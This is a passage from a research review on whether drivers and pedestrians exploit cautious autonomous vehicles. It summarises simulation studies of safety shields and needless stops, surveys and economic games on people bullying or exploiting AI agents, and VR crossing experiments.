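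Unlike a player in chicken, a driver who hasn't looked doesn't know that the AV is there, so an AV that occasionally refuses to yield can't influence him at that moment. It could influence him only by making him more careful in general, and any refusals in the meantime would cause crashes.

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023), people recruited online steered real robotic cars by remote control in a version of chicken on a single-lane road. The cars' autonomous safety systems could degrade the drivers' usual norms of reciprocity, under which people take turns giving way. This suggests that automated caution can weaken cooperation as well as prevent crashes. However, the systems were assisting human drivers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how people treat fully self-driving cars.

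## Simulation tests: what caution costs and whether others can trigger it

In a simulator, researchers can run the same encounter thousands of times and change only the AV's policy. The way they program the other road users determines what they can learn about exploitation. Scripted road users follow a fixed path. Reactive ones respond to the AV by a fixed formula, such as braking when the gap ahead shrinks. Adversarial ones try to make the AV fail, and learning ones get better at whatever earns them a reward. Tests with scripted traffic can show how much an AV's caution delays it, but they can't show that anyone would exploit that caution, because scripted road users do the same thing whether or not the AV yields.

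### Shields at a simulated junction

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, tested safety shields in the driving simulator CARLA. He made CARLA's built-in driver more reckless and sent it towards a junction without traffic signals as another car approached. The shield had to prevent a crash however the other car braked or accelerated. It also had to work with information up to 1.5 seconds old, because sensing and computing take time.

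Old information greatly increases the number of possibilities a shield must allow for. In Cano Córdoba's model, cars speed up and slow down at 2 m/s². If the AV last saw the other car 1.5 seconds ago, travelling at 10 m/s, that car may since have moved between 12.75 and 17.25 metres and may now be travelling at between 7 and 13 m/s. The shield must find an action that is safe in all of these cases.

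No run ended in a collision. With current information, the AV braked continuously until it was out of danger. The shield intervened earlier and for longer when the information was older, and it often switched on and off during a single approach because the dangerous behaviour it had allowed for didn't happen.

The model also added caution by deliberately understating the car's braking power, so the shield allowed 100 metres for a stop from 20 m/s. The safety rule, as the thesis states it, also counts the two cars as colliding whenever they are equally far from the crossing point, even if both are still well short of it. Taken literally, this would let a driver slightly ahead of the AV hold it back long before the junction just by slowing down.

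Cano Córdoba measured when the shield intervened but not how much time the AV lost. The other driver gained nothing by making the AV brake. He concedes that worst-case shields can be too cautious to be useful, and that old information makes this worse. In a second test, with pedestrians at a crossing, the AV again broke no safety rule, but it occasionally reached states in which the shield had no safe action available, because the model divides distances and speeds into coarse steps. The proof that a shield always leaves an action available holds for the model, but the simulated car moved slightly differently from the model.

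### Chased by a child

The thesis also includes a much simpler test with a hostile participant. A robot collects treasures on a grid while a simulated child chases it, and the shield must stop the two from colliding. Cano Córdoba compared a pre-emptive shield, which gives the robot a list of safe moves, with post-posed shields, which replace unsafe moves. The table shows averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. It includes only one of his two rules for choosing the replacement move, and the other gave similar results.

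| Age of information | Current | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, pre-emptive shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures, post-posed shield | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions, pre-emptive shield | 117 | 150 | 160 | 182 |
| Interventions, post-posed shield | 91 | 108 | 114 | 122 |

With the pre-emptive shield, the robot collected 40% fewer treasures when its information was three steps old than when it was current. The child chased the robot in every game, so we can't tell how much of this loss came from the chasing and how much would have occurred with a child who just wandered about the grid. The child also followed a fixed, partly random rule, so it couldn't learn which moves would drive the robot furthest from the treasure.

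With current information, the robot collected 18% more treasures when a pre-emptive shield let it choose among the safe moves than when a shield chose a replacement for an unsafe move, even though the pre-emptive shield intervened more often. Engineers may therefore be able to lose less performance to caution, without permitting anything unsafe, by letting the planner choose among the safe moves.

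### A shield or an emergency brake?

Cano Córdoba built a probabilistic shield for a simulated car park. The shield blocks an action only if the risk is too high. He compared it with an automatic emergency brake that reacts to the predicted time to a collision. An AV followed a planned path among pedestrians for 20 seconds, in 20 arrangements with random positions and velocities. Each arrangement would have led to a collision without a safety system.

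| Average over the runs | Emergency brake only | Shield only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 4.07 m | 3.95 m |
| Distance still to go | 13.2 m | 12.8 m | 14.2 m |
| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | – | 8% |

The shield gave a smoother ride than the emergency brake and kept the AV about as far from pedestrians. Using both systems together left the AV further from its destination, which suggests that the effects of separate layers of caution can add up. But the remaining distance had a standard deviation of about 5 metres across runs, so differences of a metre or so in 20 runs are weak evidence. The thesis doesn't give a collision count for each system.

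The shield's pedestrian model is more informative about exploitation than these averages. It treats a person as equally likely to move in any direction at each step, regardless of which way they were walking. Somebody walking away from the AV's path could therefore slow it almost as much as somebody walking towards it. The model also makes children's movements more erratic than adults', so a child should slow the AV more than an adult standing in the same place.

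The AV runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and may only take actions that every shield allows. In theory, two pedestrians could leave it with no permitted action, if avoiding one required it to accelerate and avoiding the other required it to brake. Cano Córdoba never saw this happen, because braking hard is nearly always safe at car-park speeds. For the same reason, a group of pedestrians who wanted to stop the AV could probably do so easily, but the simulated pedestrians weren't trying to.

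### Judging a whole manoeuvre

Some shields check only the next action. The one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will be safe. Roughly, it multiplies the chances that each step is safe, so a manoeuvre of ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe. The system learns these estimates from experience, without a model of how its surroundings behave.

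Their shield makes risky manoeuvres less likely without forbidding them. Suppose the policy would take a short route 80% of the time and a detour 20% of the time, and the short route is estimated to be 10% safe and the detour 95% safe. The shield multiplies each route's probability by its safety estimate, which gives 0.08 and 0.19, then rescales the results to add up to one. The AV then takes the short route about 30% of the time and the detour about 70% of the time.

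Ascari and colleagues tested a shielded system in LogiCity, a simulated city laid out as a grid. During school hours, pedestrians occupied squares on the shortest route, and on the larger of two maps the best safe route was a long detour. When the system learned its safety estimates during training, it broke the safety rules 87% less often than an unshielded learner that chose among the same manoeuvres, and 83% less often than a learner trained with a penalty for violations. When it learned the estimates beforehand, it committed almost no violations. The shielded system also quickly learned the best policy, so avoiding violations didn't stop it from reaching its destination.

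These figures count violations during training, and developers can do most training in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. The safety rules were also assumed to be correct, and the sensors had no noise. The pedestrians stood on fixed squares, so they couldn't discover that moving to another square would send the AV on a detour.

Predicting further ahead can also make a robot more cautious. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a model to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright over the next several steps, and used it to correct the robot's movements. With these corrections, the robot failed less often when pushed or put on different terrain. Longer prediction horizons helped the model anticipate delayed failures, but made training harder and could make the robot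 over-cautious in unfamiliar conditions. Walking is too different from driving for the numbers to apply to AVs, but an AV that predicts further ahead faces the same trade-off.

### Too cautious to merge

A motorway slip road gives other drivers a clear opportunity to get ahead of a cautious car. In *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, Yan, König and Burgard (2024) simulated one in the traffic simulator SUMO, with 3,500 vehicles arriving per hour. To make the AVs cautious, they cut the setting for how readily the cars accept small gaps to a tenth of its usual value, removed their tendency to change lane for speed, and limited them to gentler acceleration and braking.

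AVs on the slip road began to queue even when they made up only 5% of vehicles. Human-driven cars got past by changing lane and forcing motorway traffic to slow down. As the share of AVs grew, the queue lengthened until it blocked the whole merging lane, and the human drivers were stuck too. With 80% AVs, only about 30% of the vehicles that entered from the slip road got through during the simulation. With ordinary driving settings on the same road layout and with the same traffic, 96.5% of all vehicles got through.

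This is strong evidence that very timid merging causes delays in this simulator, but only weak evidence of exploitation. The simulated human drivers follow the same formulas throughout and don't learn which cars are timid. They pass the queue because they accept smaller gaps, and they would pass timid human drivers too. Their early advantage also disappears when many AVs are on the road, because those drivers need the same lane.

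Yan and colleagues then trained the AVs to cooperate. An AV on the motorway could slow down or change lane to make room for a car joining from the slip road, using only what it could sense nearby. When 80% of vehicles were AVs, this tripled the share of slip-road traffic that got through, while AVs on the motorway took slightly longer. But an AV that opens a gap can't reserve it for another AV, so a human driver could take it. When few vehicles are AVs, cooperation may mostly help the drivers who were already pushing in.

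### Finding needless stops automatically

The slip-road AVs waited because of the traffic around them, whereas Wan and colleagues looked for cases where an AV stops although nothing is in its way. In an attack called semantic denial of service, an attacker could use such flaws to make the AV brake to an emergency stop, stop permanently, or give up a turn or lane change that its route requires.

A testing program can easily detect a crash, but it needs a rule, called a test oracle, to decide whether a stop was unnecessary. Wan and colleagues' oracle consists of what they call planning invariants. Each one specifies what the AV should do in a particular driving situation if all nearby objects meet certain conditions. For example, an AV following its lane should keep going if every stationary object is completely off the road and every walking pedestrian is off the road and heading away from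 it. If the AV stops anyway, the program reports a flaw.

The conditions come from ordinary driving norms, such as those in California's driver handbook, and are deliberately strict so that a stop the oracle reports would be hard to defend. This makes the results credible, but the oracle can't judge ambiguous cases, such as a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb. Those cases are common in cities, and they are where people can most easily exploit an AV's caution without planning an attack.

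Their tool, PlanFuzz, starts with a normal simulated drive and adds objects that meet the conditions. It then measures how close the planner's code came to deciding to stop, keeps the scenes that came closest, varies them and tries again. It measures this inside the code because an AV that is close to deciding to stop may drive exactly like one that is far from it. When it started from scenes that had already led to a discovery, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw again. An existing general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

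Wan and colleagues tested two versions of the planner in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and one planner from Autoware, another open-source system. They found nine flaws, seven in both Apollo versions and two in Autoware. Eight could prevent an AV from reaching its destination, seven of those eight by making it stop permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop. The seven Apollo flaws were still present in the next major version of Apollo.

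The researchers tested three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software, running each case more than ten times. In one case, the AV was still waiting on a clear road after about half an hour, and they confirmed from the code that it would never move. They also drove a real car by hand through a mock-up of the same situation in a car park and gave the recorded laser scans to Autoware. Its planner produced a stop decision in every frame. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, although the software wasn't controlling the car.

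### Fixed margins around harmless objects

Three of the nine flaws come from safety margins. The planner adds a fixed clearance around an object or another vehicle's path, which can make an empty lane look too narrow to use. In five others, the planner misjudges what a person or object is about to do. It might treat a person standing on the pavement as about to cross, or a parked bicycle as a road user waiting for its turn. In these cases too, the code often uses a fixed distance to decide what is relevant. The remaining flaw is probably an ordinary programming mistake.

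Harmless objects can cause worse delays than pushy drivers because the objects stay put. A driver who cuts in soon moves on, and the AV speeds up again. But if the planner finds no acceptable way past a stationary object, it keeps getting the same result because its inputs don't change. The AV then stays stopped unless a rule eventually relaxes the safety margin or a person intervenes.

Wan and colleagues could only test open-source planners with hand-written rules, so their results don't show how common such flaws are in commercial robotaxis. Their evidence on robotaxis includes a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. They suspect a planning fault because the car's display showed the objects correctly, but they say they can't be sure.

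They propose several fixes but test none of them. Engineers could patch the programming mistake and reduce the margins to fix the other eight flaws, although developers may have chosen those margins to prevent crashes. A more promising idea is to make the margin depend on speed, since an AV crawling past an object needs less room than one doing 50 km/h. This could let the AV creep through a narrow space instead of stopping permanently, but the right margin would also depend on the vehicle's size and the road's condition. Another proposal is to detect suspicious arrangements of objects. A useful detector would have to distinguish an attack from rubbish left out for collection, and the AV would still need a safe way to continue.

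### Does less caution lead to more crashes?

Few of these simulations can show whether an AV would crash more if engineers made it less cautious. Yan and colleagues assume that a low-level controller prevents all collisions, so even a reckless policy would look safe in their results. Li and colleagues provide better evidence from a simulated junction, where replacing the fixed safety filter with an adjustable one ended most of the freezing. Crashes and traffic violations hardly changed in normal traffic but more than doubled in dense traffic.

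That comparison makes the fixed filter look better than it was, because the filter kept the AV almost still. If no run in dense traffic counted as both frozen and a violation, the AV with the fixed filter kept going in only 11.9% of runs, and 29% of those ended in a violation. The AV with the adjustable filter kept going in 94.2% of runs, and 8% of those ended in a violation. By this measure, the less restrictive adjustable filter was safer, but the AV using it also had a different trained policy, which may explain some of the improvement.

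Counting only the AV's own crashes may also make caution look safer than it is. Wan and colleagues warn that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision if the driver behind doesn't react in time, and that a blocked lane forces people to drive on the wrong side of the road. A fair comparison would include crashes among surrounding vehicles and count crashes per completed trip as well as per run.

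### Adversarial traffic and learned planners

Wan and colleagues suggested that PlanFuzz could later be adapted to learned planners, which were still experimental at the time of their study. Several 2026 tests of learned planners check for the opposite fault, driving into danger. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes attacks by simulated cars on two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner. A language model drafts formal descriptions of dangerous encounters, and a program turns them into movements for the attacking car.

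The results cover only encounters in which the planner could have avoided failure. On one test platform, Diffusion Planner failed in 13% of them, compared with 3% in a baseline set, and Flow Planner failed in 18%, compared with 4%. In scenarios where the attacker braked and the planner had to brake in response, Flow Planner failed 58% of the time and Diffusion Planner 15%. Every one of these failures was a collision that was the planner's fault. So a driver who expected these planners to always brake in time would sometimes be wrong.

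An attack on an AV's cameras can have a similar effect. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that small changes to camera images made four learned planners choose unsafe paths every time, with collision rates of 25.8% to 60.4%. These planners score a set of generated or stored paths and follow the highest-scoring one, with no safety filter afterwards. The paper recommends exploring such a filter as a defence, but a filter with large fixed margins could bring back the needless stops that PlanFuzz found in hand-written planners.

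The choice of benchmark also limits what these tests can show. *Off the Rails* uses NAVSIM, where other road users don't react to the AV, according to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026). Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, lets the AV's actions affect what happens next. According to the same paper, some learned planners copy the previous action of the expert driver they were trained on. Such a planner might stay stopped after someone makes it stop, but none of these attacks was designed to test this.

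An attacker trying to cause a crash tests a different weakness from a driver who wants to go first. A planner can do well against such an attacker by braking early, but that is what a pushy driver wants. To test for exploitation, researchers could reward a simulated driver for reaching its destination quickly and let it practise against a cautious AV, a more assertive AV and a realistic model of a human driver. If it learned to pull out more often in front of the cautious AV, and the AV lost time as a result, the cautious policy would be exploitable in principle. Only experiments with people can show whether they would learn the same tactic and use it.

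## Surveys and laboratory experiments: what people say and what they do

Surveys are the cheapest way to find out whether people would push in front of an AV, and researchers can run them even in cities that have no AVs. But respondents don't have to act on their answers. Laboratory experiments require people to act, usually for small sums of money and without physical danger.

### What drivers say they would do

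In 2016, the London School of Economics and the tyre company Goodyear surveyed about 12,000 people in 11 countries. One British participant thought AVs would be easy to beat: "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round." The Christian Science Monitor's *Human drivers will probably bully self-driving cars* reports that at least some respondents thought they might bully AVs out of frustration at how strictly the cars would obey the law. It adds that people viewed AVs more favourably the longer they thought about them. The British participant's remark shows that drivers had thought of the tactic before most of them had encountered an AV, but it doesn't show how many would use it.

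*Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) used a questionnaire to measure people's intention to bully human drivers and AVs, with a method that Liu explains in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (2022). The researchers gave 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea eleven traffic scenarios and asked how likely they were, from 1 to 10, to respond with a particular aggressive act. Some participants read about a human driver and the rest about an AV, and those who read about AVs reported a greater intention to bully. Men gave more aggressive answers than women, younger people more than older people, and Chinese participants more than South Koreans.

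Each participant answered about only one kind of car, so it was hard to guess which result the researchers expected. This makes the comparison fairer than asking people whether they would treat AVs worse. However, the questionnaire covers much more than exploitation. In one scenario, a slow car blocks the middle lane and the participant can overtake it on the right, which is bad manners but does not disadvantage the slow car.

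The scores are also hard to convert into behaviour. If the average rises from 3 for human drivers to 4 for AVs, every driver might be slightly pushier towards AVs, or one driver in nine might go from 1 to 10 while the others don't change. The second would be much worse for an AV at a busy junction, because one determined driver is enough to stop it. A video survey by Ma and Zhang, which Liu cites, gives some support to an uneven effect, because only drivers with an aggressive or moderate style said they would behave more aggressively towards AVs.

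People's general opinion of AVs hardly predicted whether they intended to bully them. Across both countries, the correlation between a favourable attitude and this intention was −0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In China it was −0.165, which accounts for about 3%, and in South Korea it was not significant. A publicity campaign that made people like AVs would therefore probably do little to stop them from pushing in.

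### Is it less wrong to bully a machine?

Drivers may be more willing to bully AVs because it seems safer, or because they think it matters less. In *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026) say that earlier research mostly described what bullying looks like and neglected the psychology behind it. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022) investigated the moral side in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?* They showed 956 people a video of a car braking suddenly and fully in front of another, and told them either that the car behind was an AV or that it had a human driver. Participants then rated how acceptable, risky and immoral the braking was, and how angry or disgusted it made them.

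The researchers also varied the wording. Some questions asked only about the aggressive behaviour, while others also said whether it was directed at the AV or the human driver. Participants judged the braking less harshly when the victim was an AV and the question said so. This moral difference may not be very strong if it depends on a reminder, although the sensors on a robotaxi's roof could provide the same reminder in traffic. Braking also gains the driver no time, so the result is more relevant to griefing than to drivers who want to go first.

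Anger is another possible motive. In a separate study that Liu describes, 622 people rated how angry various annoying driving behaviours would make them. They reported more anger when an AV was responsible than when a human did the same thing, and those who saw AVs as less able to think and plan were angrier. Liu also cites a survey by Lee and colleagues in which people judged a self-driving car's actions to be unintentional but still chose to react more aggressively to them. Someone who says in a survey that he would cut in front of an AV may therefore want revenge for being held up. An AV that drove less timidly might annoy him less, but a credible threat of not yielding could make him angrier.

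### Surveys that found no difference

Liu's group also ran two experiments on politeness, and in both, participants gave similar answers about AVs and ordinary cars. Participants read nine everyday scenarios, such as driving behind another car. In one experiment, the researchers asked how likely they were to do the polite thing, such as keeping a comfortable distance. In the other, they asked about the impolite alternative, such as following closely.

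This result deserves as much weight as the bullying survey, since the method was similar and most traffic encounters are closer to these scenarios than to aggression. Liu suggests that people may apply the same etiquette to all cars, that the label "automated" may not have stood out enough in the questionnaire, or that people may treat AVs differently only when the driving is hostile or annoying. A study by Wong, which Liu also cites, found that drivers reacted in nearly the same way to automated and manual cars when they had to negotiate with them, except that those facing an AV were more likely to keep driving because they thought they had right of way.

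Cyclists sometimes yield to AVs even when the cyclists have right of way. In *Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections* (2020), participants watched video animations of junctions where the cyclist had right of way. They yielded to automated cars more often after first seeing a negative video than after a positive one. Participants who trusted the cars' capabilities less were more inclined to slow down.

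When cyclists give up their right of way to AVs, they are doing the opposite of exploiting them. If cyclists come to trust AVs and stop doing this, AVs will have to yield more often, but the cyclists will only be using a right they always had.

### A car that punishes bullies

Cooper and colleagues tested what people do when an AV actually gives way, and whether it can teach them to stop taking advantage. Participants played 20 rounds of an online game in which cars had to cross a one-lane bridge. In each round, one car started noticeably closer to the bridge and had right of way. This was the participant's car in half of the rounds. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

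The 18 people in the control group met the car that always backed off. The other 37 met the retaliating car. If they bullied it, it limited what they could earn in the next round, and it went back to cooperating once they had respected its right of way.

The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever, but the AV would never get across either. Cooper and colleagues therefore looked for the policy that is best for the AV among those that keep the other driver's earnings below a limit. They call this a Stackelberg punishment. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a policy and the other then makes the best response to it. The AV chooses its policy π to

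maximise *V*₁(π, *M*(π)) subject to *V*₂(π, *M*(π)) ≤ θ.

Here *M*(π) is the driver's best response to the policy, *V*₁ is the AV's expected score, *V*₂ is the driver's, and θ is the limit on the driver's score. Without the limit, the formula gives the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium. In this game, an AV that maximized only its own score would bully the driver by taking the bridge first every time, even when the driver has right of way.

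To compute the punishment, the researchers simplified the game to four positions for each car and ten turns for each player, which still produced a tree of about 2.6 million situations. Their algorithm works backwards from the ends of the tree. In each situation, it records the AV's best possible score for each score the driver might end up with. When it reaches the start of the game, it picks the best of these within the limit. With θ set at two cents, the AV drives onto the bridge, blocks it for 18 seconds and then crosses. This punishes the driver without risking a collision, which avoids the main objection to an AV that sometimes refuses to brake.

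About 15% of participants never bullied the car. All 16 people in the control group who bullied it at least once did so again. Of the 31 who did so in the punished group, 14 stopped after the first time and 17 did it again, though most of those 17 stopped after a few rounds. The difference in how many people repeated the behaviour is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). One participant explained that the money gained by barging through "was quickly lost in the next round".

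The horn may have contributed to this. The car honked while somebody was bullying it and throughout each round of punishment, and no group received the punishment without the horn. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, although participants' comments suggest that the punishment mattered more. They also report anecdotally that when the car stayed silent, people didn't understand why it was retaliating. The horn may therefore have worked mainly by helping people understand the punishment, in which case a driver who meets a slow robotaxi with no explanation would learn nothing from it.

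The punishment was also more severe than it needed to be. In the simplified game, the driver earned about 12 cents for going first and about 10 for going second, so bullying gained two cents. The punishment cut the driver's next payment to two cents, a loss of at least eight. On these figures, bullying would stop being worthwhile if it were punished more than a quarter of the time.

Even a quarter would be hard to achieve on a real road. The AV would have to meet the same driver again, recognise him and find a place to hold him up. Doing so would also delay its own passengers and everyone behind him, and the police might reasonably treat deliberately blocking a road as illegal. The experiment gives better evidence that people exploit a submissive car than that retaliation is a practical remedy.

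### Is it the caution or the machine?

The people on the bridge might have bullied any car that always backed off, whether a person or a computer was driving. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people are more willing to take advantage of a machine than of a person. The researchers recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, to play short economic games for money against either an anonymous human or an AI agent. They set the AI agents to cooperate as often as human players did, so the two kinds of partner differed mainly in how the instructions described them.

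In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player can then share, which gives both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each earns more by being selfish whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both are selfish. The researchers also used Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, betraying a cooperative partner leaves a player better off than the partner but worse off than if both had cooperated. In the researchers' own Reciprocity game, after one player takes a risk for no extra gain, the other can split two dollars with that player or keep it all.

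| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% |

Participants expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, so distrust doesn't explain the differences. Second players in the Trust game didn't have to guess, because they already knew their partner had cooperated. In Stag Hunt, where beating a cooperative partner would have cost them money, people cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with humans, so a simple desire to beat a machine doesn't explain the differences either. In the Reciprocity game, people who kept the money felt less guilty if they had taken it from an AI.

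The evidence is strongest for the Trust game and weakest for the two games that most resemble traffic, the Prisoner's Dilemma and chicken. The differences in those two games are significant on a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but both p-values would be just above 0.05 on a two-sided test. When the chicken experiment was repeated, more people cooperated with the AI than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to somewhat weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Trust result replicated with 422 people, half of whom were told that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented.

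Other experiments with computer players have had similar results. *The art of compensation* describes a review of more than 90 of them, which concluded that people behave more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial, and try to exploit those players. It also describes an experiment in which groups of six had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups with three AI members were no more successful than all-human groups, but their human members ended up with more money on average.

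### The same games in Japan

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. It explains the Prisoner's Dilemma with a driving example. Two cars approach a stretch of road narrowed by a broken-down truck. If both slow down, they can pass each other. If only one slows down, it loses time, and the other can gain time by pushing through. If neither slows down, both have to stop.

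Japanese participants treated the AI much as they treated people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with both at nearly the same rate (41% and 42%). Second players in the Trust game cooperated with 66% of humans and 56% of AI agents, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the American data, the gap was 41 percentage points. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

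Karpus and colleagues claim in their abstract that exploitation of AI agents is absent in Japan, but their evidence is too weak to show this. They calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They have better evidence that Japan and the United States differ. In the Trust game, the gap between how participants treated humans and AI was significantly smaller in Japan, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the difference between the countries was not significant. They speculate that if people behave in traffic as they do in these games, robotaxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York.

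### Crossing a virtual street

Researchers can study both explanations together in virtual reality, because they can change what a car is and how it behaves. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, had 36 people in headsets deliver pizzas across a busy virtual street. Traffic came in two waves about three seconds apart. Participants could either step out in front of the second wave or wait until all the cars had passed.

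The first car in the second wave was either an AV or a human-driven car. The researchers told participants that AVs would always stop. When participants signalled to a human driver with a hand gesture, the driver stopped half the time. In urgent rounds, participants could earn a bonus only by stepping out before the second wave had passed.

Participants stepped out in front of an AV 73% of the time and in front of a human-driven car 26% of the time when they didn't know whether the human driver would stop. When the researchers restricted the comparison to cases with equal crash risk, the figures were 71% and 72%. This suggests that participants crossed in front of AVs because it was safe, and that they would have crossed in front of equally safe human drivers too.

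The second comparison is weaker than it looks. To equalise the risk, Şahin and colleagues removed the cases in which people stepped out in front of a human driver without knowing whether he would stop. This selected cases partly by what participants had done, which undoes some of the benefit of randomising the cars. In many of the remaining cases, the driver had already agreed to stop, so the pedestrian wasn't taking advantage of him. With 36 participants, the data also can't rule out a real difference of several percentage points in either direction.

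The result doesn't necessarily contradict the economic games. The games held risk roughly constant and found that people were less considerate towards machines, by 13 percentage points in the game of chicken. In the virtual street, the difference in risk changed behaviour by 47 points. Both lower consideration and lower risk could affect a real pedestrian, and the risk would probably matter more.

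Other people in the scene also affected whether participants stepped out. Participants did so 38% of the time when they were alone and 16% of the time when a police officer was present, even though he caught offenders only half the time and they lost only the points for that delivery. A mother and child waiting at the kerb made no overall difference. When another pedestrian walked out first, the rate rose to 74%, but that pedestrian also stopped the traffic, so participants only had to follow. Urgency raised the rate of stepping out from 35% to 49%. The officer's effect on crossing did not differ significantly between AVs and human-driven cars, so ordinary enforcement might protect both.

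Telling participants that AVs always stop probably affected the outcome. Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study of 180 people in which pedestrians waited longer before crossing when some or all of the cars were AVs. They suggest that people behave differently once they learn what AVs do. In the same study, some teenagers noticed that the cars reacted to them and stepped back and forth to play with the cars, a simple form of griefing.

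In several other experiments, people were cautious around automated vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality study by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues with 55 people in Delft. Participants who recognised a vehicle as automated said they trusted it more, but were generally less inclined to cross in front of it. Ye and colleagues also cite a driving-simulator experiment by Sultana and Hassan, in which 42 drivers merged near groups of recognisable automated trucks. They merged more safely than they otherwise did, with about 20% more time to a potential collision, and drove more smoothly. In contrast, a survey of 493 Australians by Zhao and colleagues found that people saw less risk in crossing in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones.

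Ye and colleagues studied how pedestrians choose gaps between automated trucks. They showed 603 people in China a first-person video of nine trucks passing at 20 km/h, with gaps that grew from two seconds to nine. Participants pressed a button at the last moment when they felt safe to cross. On average, they accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, and about 10% accepted three seconds or less. Participants who trusted automated trucks more perceived less risk, and those who perceived less risk accepted shorter gaps.

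The study is large and recent, but it can't show exploitation because nobody saw trucks with human drivers. The trucks also never slowed down, so there was no caution to exploit. The gaps always came in the same order, so anyone who accepted the five-second gap had already waited through gaps of two, three and four seconds. Some may have accepted it because they were tired of waiting.

### Stakes, pay and repetition

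Crashes in these experiments cost almost nothing. In Karpus and colleagues' chicken game, a player earned 70 points if both gave way, 100 for pushing in while the other gave way, 20 for giving way while the other pushed in, and nothing if both pushed in. Crashing therefore earned a player only 20 points (40 cents) less than giving way alone, and pushing in earned more on average unless the other player pushed in more than 60% of the time. For a pedestrian deciding whether to step in front of a real car, the equivalent threshold can be as low as one in a million. The game can show whether people are less considerate towards a machine, but not how many would step in front of a moving car.

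Even at these stakes, most people gave way to the AI agent in chicken, though they would never play it again. The agent pushed in about 31% of the time, like the human players it copied, so participants would have earned about 29 cents more on average by pushing in than by giving way.

Removing the danger makes more sense in the bridge game, because a perfectly cautious AV would remove it too. The game tests what people do when they are certain the car will back off, and nearly nine in ten of the control group bullied it. It doesn't test how much doubt would deter them. In the virtual street experiment, Şahin and colleagues told participants that a fatal crash would end the experiment and cost them the variable part of their payment, which was at most two euros. Most participants still wouldn't step out in front of a human driver who might not stop. If a small and partly imaginary loss deters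 people that much, a slight doubt about a real AV's brakes could deter many.

The pay was more realistic. One cent for every two seconds is 18 dollars an hour, so participants on the bridge valued their time at roughly an ordinary wage. But money was almost the only thing at stake, and players may do things in a game that they wouldn't do on the road. The control group knew that they were taking advantage of the car, since only 32% described their own driving as fair, while 91% said that the car's was.

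The other car was also empty. The AI agents' points in the original American games and in Japan didn't benefit any person, and the 2025 paper cites research showing that people share more with a computer when its earnings go to a human. People might therefore treat a robotaxi better when they can see a passenger inside. If so, experiments with empty virtual cars overstate how often people would exploit occupied ones.

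Repetition made the car's behavior much easier to learn than it would be in traffic. Participants met the same car at the same bridge in all twenty rounds, which lasted at most 26 seconds each, or less than nine minutes in total. Even so, most needed a few rounds to discover that the car would back off. City drivers meet robotaxis in many different places, and when one brakes, they often can't tell whether it braked for them or for something else.

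Learning can't explain the results of the economic games, because each person played only once. Two thirds of the Americans who played second in the Trust game took the money from an AI that had just cooperated with them. They had no earlier experience with that agent and no reputation to protect, and they knew exactly what it had done. Drivers are rarely that certain what an approaching AV will do, so how often they exploit one may depend more on how clearly it shows that it will yield than on their scruples.

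## Experiments with physical vehicles

Experiments with a real vehicle can expose participants to some of the danger that games and headsets leave out, but ethics rules limit how much. Researchers have therefore driven the car very slowly, or asked people to indicate when they would cross without actually crossing. Most have also used a disguised human driver instead of real automation.

### A car that plays chicken

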